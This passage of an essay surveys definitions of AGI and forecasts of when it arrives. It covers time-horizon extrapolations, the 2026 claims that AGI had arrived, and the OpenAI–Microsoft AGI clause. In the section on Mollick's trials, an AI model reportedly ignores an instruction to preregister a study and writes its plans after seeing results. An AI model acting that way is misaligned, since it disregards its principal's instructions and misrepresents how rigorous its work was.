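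A survey from 2019 suggests that researchers may also overlook differences between definitions that should affect their forecasts. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task". This is close to the median-worker definition, and should be much easier to meet than a definition that requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet the median forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the stricter definition in a 2016 survey, which Zhang and colleagues recalculated with the same method. The two groups answered three years apart, so a change in opinion may have hidden the effect of the easier standard. But many respondents seem to have had a general idea of human-level AI in mind and given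 a date for that.

Forecast dates depend on how the question is asked, even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the others for the probability after fixed periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away based on answers to the first form and 34 years away based on answers to the second. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave both equal weight.

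*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) also combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations, which gives 2073. If the two questions concern the same event, this is fairer than quoting only 2047, as many people do. But if respondents understood them differently, 2073 is an average of answers about two different events and isn't a forecast of either.

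### Professionals, programmers and knowledge workers

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In spring 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost at most five times as much as human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise when people get better tools.

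This is far stricter than Altman's median human, and the word "every" makes it much harder to meet. Suppose there are 100 such occupations, and at some date AI has a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each. If the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of meeting the standard in all 100. In reality they aren't independent, but a single occupation where AI falls short can still delay AGI for years. The price limit is looser than the one from AI Impacts, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

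The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

People who quote only "2050" leave out the condition that it happens at all. If the chance that it ever happens is 80%, and the chance that it happens by 2050 if it does is 50%, then the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, or around 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

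The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts a much narrower event that it calls the automated coder. It arrives when a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a later update, the group said its timelines had shortened slightly again.

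The automated coder concerns only one occupation, and AI could meet that definition while human engineers are still useful. Similarly, a farmer might rather lose all his farmhands than give up his machines, but still want someone to drive them. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect the automated coder in 2028 and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI in 2050.

Scott Alexander's definition in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* is between these two. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives even odds that AI will actually be doing half of these jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. So the same views might lead him to name a year in the mid-2040s if he were asked when AI will do most office work.

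### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR times people on a set of mainly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 16-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person 16 hours.

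In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the model's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones.

A person works about 167 hours in a month. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, it reaches 167 hours after

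d × log₂(167 / h) months.

METR found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimated about four. The results are:

| Success rate | Horizon in spring 2026 | Doublings needed | Months, if it doubles every 4 | Months, if it doubles every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 | 24 |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.8 | 23 | 40 |
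| 95% | about half an hour | 8.4 | 34 | 59 |

Counting from May 2026, the dates run from the summer of 2027 to the spring of 2031. METR didn't measure the 95% horizon, so the estimate assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. The odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 3.1 hours, so they should be 19 to 1, or 95%, at about half an hour. The 95% row matters most to an employer, who would be unlikely to keep a bookkeeper who got the monthly accounts wrong half the time.

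The doubling time may also change. If the 80% horizon doubles in four months and each further doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work-month after 18 months, instead of 23 with a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% more time, it needs 29 months. The difference is much greater for distant targets. Fifteen doublings, which would take the horizon from 3.1 hours to about fifty years of work, would take 32 months if doublings get faster and 127 if they get slower.

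The AI Futures Project's model of the automated coder relies on METR's time horizon, so its forecast depends on whether the horizon's doubling gets faster or slower. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing that one parameter could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049, and proposes a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. The simpler model is easier to check, but it doesn't show whether the trend will speed up.

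Even if the extrapolation is right, it covers only a small part of the work that definitions of AGI include. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a program can usually check the results. A manager's month includes meetings, requests that change halfway through and work that nobody can score automatically. On the Remote Labor Index, success didn't even decline as projects got longer.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured a wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed on most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.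 But the study used text-based tasks that language models could attempt, and it counted minimally sufficient work as a success. A firm expects better than minimally sufficient work from the median bookkeeper, whose job also includes tasks that aren't text-based.

A long time horizon also doesn't show that a system can learn. The model begins each task with no memory of the others, and developers can lengthen its horizon by training it on more software problems. A system that never learns anything after its release could therefore reach a horizon of 167 hours. It would have to keep track of what it discovered during a month-long project, but it could then forget everything and be no better at the next one.

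### Disagreement about definitions and about progress

The forecasts so far, in order of date:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo), April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests, including the SAT and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |
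| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

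Different people made these forecasts at different times, so the table can't show how much of the spread comes from the definitions. That requires comparing the same group's answers to different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, both groups expect it about twenty years after that milestone, though someone who thinks AGI means good programming agents might treat the two as nearly the same.

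Measuring disagreement about progress requires comparing different groups' answers to the same question. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2042. People who expect rapid progress may well be more likely to answer a survey about AI forecasting, but the choice of milestone explains little of the twelve-year gap between the groups.

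Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland use the same model and the same milestone, but Lifland expects the automated coder later. A better definition of the milestone would not help them agree. In a comparison published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that the biggest reason outside the model is a difference in intuition about recent progress in coding agents, which seems to Kokotajlo, but not to him, to lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028.

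How much forecast dates vary with the definition depends partly on whether the forecaster expects AI to speed up AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Someone who expects such an acceleration will give earlier dates for nearly every definition, and the dates will be closer together because AI would move from one milestone to the next more quickly.

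Recent results suggest that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be too cautious about software. It expected the longest 80% time horizon to be about three and a half hours at the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours in May. This is a reason to expect the eight-hour milestone before 2030, but it is weaker evidence about the 2050 date, which also depends on every other non-physical occupation.

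A very small survey produced much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, says that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. It found that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. About two thirds therefore thought AGI already existed or would within five years, while the median answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply a 50% chance only by around 2057.

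"A wide range" is much easier to satisfy than "every occupation", and "a well-trained person" can mean someone far below the 90th percentile of professionals. The definitions could therefore explain much of the difference, but so could the sample. The researchers also disagreed about whether AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, with 52.4% saying it would. Since 66% thought AGI already existed or would exist within five years, at least 18% must have held both views, and most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon.

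### A forecast for the learning definition

Most of these forecasts would come true if a system had all the necessary skills on the day of its release. A forecast for the learning definition needs criteria that such a system can't meet just because its developers trained it for the test. For example, one could ask when a single AI system will do the following:

- A committee draws 20 remote jobs at random after the developer has released the system.
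- The system spends 60 working days in each job, with the same manuals, software and corrections as a group of newly trained people.
- The developer may not adapt it to any of the jobs, though the system may keep notes or update its own weights.
- By the last day, it works as well as the median member of the human group in at least 18 jobs, and it has improved at least as much as that person since the first day.
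- It still does earlier work correctly when the committee tests it again.

The fourth criterion has a flaw, because a system that starts out nearly perfect has no room to improve. The committee would have to replace the jobs the system already knew with less familiar ones. That might become difficult if developers had trained it for almost everything, because the procedures of individual firms might be the only unfamiliar material left. The question would also be expensive to resolve, which may be one reason forecasters prefer exams and video games.

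Some forecasts concern parts of this ability. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after only 20 minutes of play, and the median answer was within ten years. The researchers also expected it to take 12 years before an AI could spend time in a virtual world and then write down the equations that govern it. Both tasks limit or involve experience, as Chollet recommends, but neither tests whether the system remembers anything a month later.

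In his June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work, which covers nearly all of the learning definition. After six months as his video editor, such an AI would understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. He also gave 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. So he expected AI to handle this demanding office task about four years before it could learn any office job.

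Amodei was more optimistic. In February 2026, he saw a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two, which means by February 2028. Alexander gives no date, but he says one reason AGI might come later than he expects is that AI may fail to learn continually, and notes and other makeshift memories may not compensate.

Patel's example of the editor could serve as a rough test of continual learning, but Amodei didn't say what would count as solving it. Suppose that in early 2028, models keep such good notes that they rarely repeat a mistake, but they still can't acquire an editor's sense of timing. Amodei could reasonably say that continual learning had been solved, while Patel could reasonably disagree because he would still need human editors.

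## Has AGI already arrived?

People have claimed since at least 2023 that AGI has arrived, often relying on modest definitions. In October of that year, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that models such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI, mainly because a single model could handle a huge range of topics and tasks. Goertzel had long used this breadth to distinguish AGI from narrow AI, and by that standard they were right. But the ChatGPT of 2023 could not have held a job as a firm's bookkeeper, so it did not meet the standard of a median human one could hire.

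In January 2025, PYMNTS ran an article headlined *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. It was based on an interview in which Altman discussed the ARC-AGI challenge, so PYMNTS probably mistook a good score on that puzzle test for AGI itself. Two weeks later, Altman denied that OpenAI had built AGI. He later suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might have arrived without anyone noticing, and Windows Central quotes him as admitting that "we never defined that".

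Several people did offer definitions in 2026. Early in the year, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay that defined AGI as the ability to figure things out and concluded that agents able to work on a task for a long time already had it. This definition sounds like Altman's meta-skill but is easier to meet, because figuring something out once is easier than learning a job. An agent that finds a missing invoice by searching three inboxes has figured something out, but it hasn't learned much if it has to search all three again next month.

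At about the same time, the scholars whose argument Johnson reported concluded in a Nature comment that AI already has general intelligence. That is a reasonable use of the word "general", but an employer can't infer from it whether the system can do a particular job.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, used a lower standard when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AI had already reached AGI. His example, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, was an agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. An agent could meet this standard through luck, as it could Suleyman's test of making a million dollars.

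The investor Marc Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that several companies' models had all reached AGI at about the same time, a few months earlier. TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* gives his standard as "as smart as a person". His evidence was that 99% of the time, AI gives him a better answer than almost any expert he could ask. But experts' jobs involve much more than answering questions.

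### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* (Asianet Newsable) quotes him more fully, as calling it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

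When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and that AGI was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate* points out that OpenAI's launch materials don't make the claim either.

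Brockman had been vaguer about the model in an interview he recorded before the launch, Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). According to a Chinese report on the interview, 卜's *OpenAI总裁*, he said that OpenAI would cross most people's threshold for AGI with its previous model, Astra or the next one.

Brockman did give reasons. Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra'yı duyurdu*, a Turkish report, says he mentioned century-old mathematical problems that AI had solved, and claimed that Astra could do everything a person can do with a computer. If the second claim were true, it would go a long way towards meeting the median-worker definition. But OpenAI itself reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of carrying out business processes across several applications. These scores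 are big achievements, but they are well short of what Brockman claimed.

On 6 September, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again* and TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* both suggest that he was really selling chips. He has an interest, but so do most people who know these systems well, so the claim has to be judged on the evidence. The bigger problem is that neither he nor Brockman stated a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes.

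Altman had apparently taken a different view a few days earlier. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast that AGI was "an irrelevant marketing term". This is weak evidence, because Hermes is a blog apparently written by an AI model, and it doesn't name the podcast. But the remark resembles others he has made. In the summer of 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Fortune (2025).

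But Altman used the idea readily in July 2026. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese summary of another podcast, reports that he considered AGI very close and GPT-5.6 near the threshold. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* reports that he went further later that month, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". The singularity usually means the point at which AI surpasses people and improves itself faster than they can follow, so reaching it before AGI would be odd.

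### Those who say no

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, described them in a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025 as "deeply flawed imitators". He thinks people mistake them for minds because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to see human qualities in a program that talks. His objection is to how the models work, which might not matter to an employer if an imitation of a bookkeeper kept the books correctly for a year. Imitation matters more for the learning definition, but Astra's success at games without instructions is hard to explain by imitation alone, unless it had practised on very similar ones.

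Yann LeCun's objection is also about method. In September 2026, Alliancy reported that he calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His forecast that they will stall could be right, but someone who disagrees with it may still think that AGI hasn't arrived.

In October 2026, after Astra's release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought it could take five to ten years, and that by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030. The article also lists what he considered missing in April, including continual learning, memory and consistency. His company competes with OpenAI, which gives him a reason to deny that a rival reached AGI first, but he would also gain from claiming AGI for Google's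 own models and hasn't done so.

Even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more reserved than its president. In an essay for the launch, he wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

Todd considered four prominent definitions of AGI in the spring and concluded that AI met none of them. He listed tasks that AI did worse than almost anyone, including organising work that takes more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. Some of his examples have dated quickly. He noted that the best models couldn't finish a Pokémon game that children can finish, but Astra can reportedly complete the puzzle game Portal in a few hours. His example of longer work has held up better, partly because few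 benchmarks test it.

He also answered people who say that the raw intelligence is already there and needs only the right harness. If nobody has built that harness, he replied, then nobody has AGI yet. This seems right for the median-worker definition, since an employer can't hire a model that still lacks the harness it needs to be a good co-worker.

Independent testing also makes Astra look less impressive. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found it worse at customer support and at reasoning about long documents. The firm also found that Astra's rate of made-up answers had fallen from 92% to 51%, while OpenAI measured 4.2% in its own tests. The two tests must have used very different questions, and an employer would want to know which questions are more like her work.

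### A professor's "almost"

In November, Ethan Mollick, unlike Brockman and Huang, defined AGI before giving his verdict. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines it as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. He admits that this leaves out most jobs, because they also involve the physical world and other people. He then tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on hard tasks and concluded that it was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

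One task was to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. Fable studied the keyboard's software, worked out how to control its lights and respond to its knob, and wrote six games, all from one prompt. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for this, so the result is good evidence that Fable can figure things out.

Mollick also asked Fable for original research in his own field. It found that when Colorado cut the fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, but several later measures of business activity did not rise comparably. On a first read, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, and close to a real contribution. But it ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. He had told it to preregister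 the study, which means publicly registering the plan before looking at the results. It didn't, and it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results.

A similar weakness showed up when he had it recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable's first version was accurate but dull, and its second was childish. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but found none of them on its own. This matters a lot for hiring, because a manager can accept a dull first draft, but if she has to find every fault herself, she spends much of her time doing the employee's job.

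His trials have obvious limits. He had early access, chose the tasks himself and judged most of the results alone. No human has fully checked the research paper, and he stopped an experiment in running a business before it could make or lose money. Even so, he tested the system on whole projects, which are closer to real work than most benchmarks are.

### One definition at a time

The table applies the main definitions to the best systems of November 2026. Its evidence comes from different models, so it overstates the case that any single system meets a definition. AGI Society makes this point about a proposed proof that would solve a famous mathematics problem, which OpenAI announced within days of the AGI claims. An unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

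| Definition | Main evidence | Met | Not met | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General as opposed to narrow AI | One model codes, writes and plays new games | Yes, since about 2023 | | |
| Median-worker definition | 85% on GDPval, 16% on the Remote Labor Index, 12% on GDPx | Many self-contained office tasks | Nearly any remote job | Months in an ordinary job |
| OpenAI's Charter | The same, and 41% on AutomationBench | Parts of programming and mathematics | Outperforming people at most valuable work | Quality compared with practitioners in most occupations |
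| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | GDPval, ARC-AGI-3 | The skilled median on many written tasks | Lasting learning, if it is a prerequisite | Most of a list that nobody has drawn up |
| Learning definition | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with memory | Learning small games within a session | Learning on the job as people do | Sixty days in unfamiliar jobs |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 | Mathematics, reading and writing | Long-term memory storage, in 2025 | All newer models |
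| Forecasting Research Institute | Zero in law on GDPx | Possibly the price limit | The 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | Most occupations |
| Mollick's definition | His trials of Fable 5.2 | Programming, and much of research | Judgment and noticing its own faults | Running a business |

Much of the disagreement is between people who have the first row in mind and people who have one of the others in mind. Someone who remembers when no program could both write a story and play Go may feel sure that a system that does both has reached the old goal, while an employer who tries to fill a job with that system will feel just as sure that it hasn't.

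Current systems fairly clearly don't meet the median-worker definition yet, because Altman's version requires a co-worker that can do anything one would be happy to have a remote colleague do. The learning definition is harder to judge. A year ago, the best models could hardly learn an unfamiliar game, and now they do so with fewer actions than most people need. There is still little evidence on whether their learning lasts. If somebody ran the 60-day test and a system with good notes did as well as the new employees, the learning definition could turn out to be closer to being met than the median-worker definition.

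### Would anyone notice?

Another way to test the claim is to look for the effects a hireable AI would have on the economy. Suppose a system as capable as the median remote worker went on sale for a tenth of that worker's salary. Accounting firms would take on more clients without hiring, and competition would lower the price of bookkeeping. Companies would advertise fewer remote jobs, and start-ups with five employees would do as much business as firms with fifty.

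Most of this would take time to appear in statistics. Suppose 10% of firms buy the system in its first year and stop replacing remote staff who leave, but don't dismiss anyone. If a fifth of staff leave in a year, total remote employment falls by only 2%, a drop that a mild downturn could easily cause. But hiring falls by 10%, because these firms no longer hire. The effect should therefore show first among people looking for their first job.

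There is some sign of this. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers, though it doesn't find that AI is displacing workers in general. The gap could arise without AGI. If AI helps an experienced bookkeeper do the simple entries she used to give to a trainee, her firm needs fewer trainees, even though the AI can't do a trainee's whole job.

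AI adoption is growing, but not explosively. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large firms are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that report any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

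Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern in software, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

All these figures came out before Astra, so they can't refute what Brockman and Huang said about it. But they are relevant to the claims that Sequoia, Andreessen and Huang made earlier in the year. If the systems described in those claims had been as good as a median hire, the flat profit figure would be surprising.

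Slow adoption still wouldn't settle whether AGI has arrived, because it has causes unrelated to ability. A firm needs months to try out a system and may have to renegotiate contracts or wait for its insurer. Clients may insist on a human who answers for mistakes. Even Altman has admitted that he was among those who expected too much too soon, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. Under the definition of Morris and colleagues, a system would still be an AGI if the law banned its use.

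However, one common explanation for slow adoption is that firms have to reorganise before they can benefit from AI, which suggests that AI doesn't yet meet the median-worker definition. Brockman said in the spring that "you absolutely need to retool your workflow around these AIs". A firm doesn't have to do that for a median new bookkeeper, who reads the existing instructions, asks where things are and fits in. If a system is useful only after a firm has rearranged the work to suit it, it may be an excellent tool, but it isn't yet the co-worker Altman described.

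Revenue doesn't prove that AGI has arrived either. If a million programmers each pay $20,000 a year for an AI that saves them a fifth of their time, its developer earns $20 billion even though the AI fills no jobs. Revenue can also grow because prices rise. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra, compared with $4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Todd expects AI that can do a wide range of jobs by 2030, partly by extrapolating revenue, but the same revenue could come from very good tools that people use in their existing jobs.

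Caporal's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* reports that 437 of 515 large US companies mentioned AI in the annual reports they filed in 2026, but only Meta used terms such as AGI or superintelligence. This is weak evidence about Astra, since Meta's report dates from January and many companies won't file their next one until 2027.

### Who moved the goalposts?

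People who think AGI is here often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. Andreessen's example is the Turing test, which people treated as the standard for decades and then ignored once ChatGPT "blew right through" it. He exaggerates a little, since Mollick credits GPT-4.5, a much later model, with passing. But he has a point. Researchers once thought that solving Winograd puzzles required common sense and that playing Go well required intuition, yet few people changed their minds about machine intelligence when AI mastered both.

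It can be reasonable to drop a test after a machine passes it. A test stands in for something harder to measure, and people may discover only after the machine passes that it didn't need what they cared about. They learned this about chess from Deep Blue. To tell such a discovery from an excuse, one can check whether the sceptic wrote down a standard before the result and has kept to it.

Nilsson's standard of doing most paid jobs dates from 2005, and the one in OpenAI's Charter from 2018. No current system meets either. ARC Prize's caution about Astra's score wasn't a new objection, because it had said the same when it launched the test. Chollet had written in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. That rule allows for new tests once AI passes the old ones, but a sceptic can always ask for more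 time to think of another task.

Marcus also wrote down his standard at the end of 2024, when he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks and took success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to the same list when he answered Huang in September 2026, so he hadn't changed his standard, but it was high from the start. Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays and make Nobel-worthy discoveries. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still fall short of eight. The list is a sensible test for AI that rivals the most gifted people, but failing it doesn't show that a system falls short of the median worker.

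The opposite charge is that companies weaken the definition of AGI until their products meet it. Heath made this charge in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* in December 2024, after Altman predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and matter much less. OpenAI had earlier said that AGI could "elevate humanity". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, also describes how the term's meaning has slipped since it was confined to technical papers. The oldest definition, Gubrud's from 1997, supports them because it required AGI to be able to run a factory, which nobody who announced AGI in 2026 required.

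The best check on the September claim is the clear standard Brockman himself had set. In the spring, about five months before Astra's release, he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI", and he put himself at "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI to remain jagged but to have a floor, so that it could do almost any intellectual task that people do on their computers. On GDPx in November, Astra completed less than 10% of the work and scored zero in both law and finance. The tasks were hard and safety filters held the model back, but a model that met Brockman's standard should have done much better.

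So the evidence supports the charge against the companies better than the charge against the sceptics, at least for September 2026. OpenAI could have measured Astra against its own Charter, which it has never withdrawn. Instead, its president described a feeling about an era. Todd thinks such claims do harm because they are "rhetorically deflationary". People who hear that AGI is here and see that little has changed may conclude that AGI was never a big deal, and ignore warnings about systems that really could do almost everything people do.

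Predictions about AGI can also leave the term undefined. On 8 October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich published the latest *State of AI Report*, an annual review that makes predictions and grades them a year later. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the last of its nine new predictions is just "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich usually grades strictly. He counted only two of the previous year's ten predictions as fully correct, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so in a year he could mark it right or wrong on the same facts.

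## Who can declare that AGI has arrived, and should anything depend on it?

If Benaich grades his prediction too generously, he will lose little beyond some credibility. OpenAI and Microsoft had far more at stake. For almost seven years, they had agreements under which the arrival of AGI would have changed Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology and, at least in the later versions, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

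### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' public statements.

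The contract's definition became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, a copy of a short news item, the 36-page agreement from 2019 defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is almost the same but uses "systems" instead of "system", so a collection of specialised programs would be less likely to qualify under the contract.

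OpenAI's board also had the sole power to decide when the company had met the definition, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. Microsoft had reason to worry, because a board that wanted to end its rights could have chosen whichever reading of "humans" and "most" OpenAI's latest model satisfied.

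A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial measure. The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of that report, so his account is third-hand, and neither company has published the agreement.

The measure makes sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay them in full. It is a poor measure of intelligence because profit depends on competition as well as ability. A bookkeeping system that made $20 billion a year in profit would reach $100 billion in five years. If a rival offered an equally good system and the first system's profit fell to $2 billion a year, it would take fifty years, even though it was just as capable.

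Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has an even stricter standard: 10% growth in world GDP. METR lists it among the economic definitions of AGI and traces it to a remark he made in February 2025. His company then stood to lose a great deal if OpenAI declared AGI. This doesn't show that he chose the standard for that reason, but a contract shouldn't let either side choose the standard.

### From a board to a panel to a calendar

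On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). They changed the terms again in a joint announcement on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
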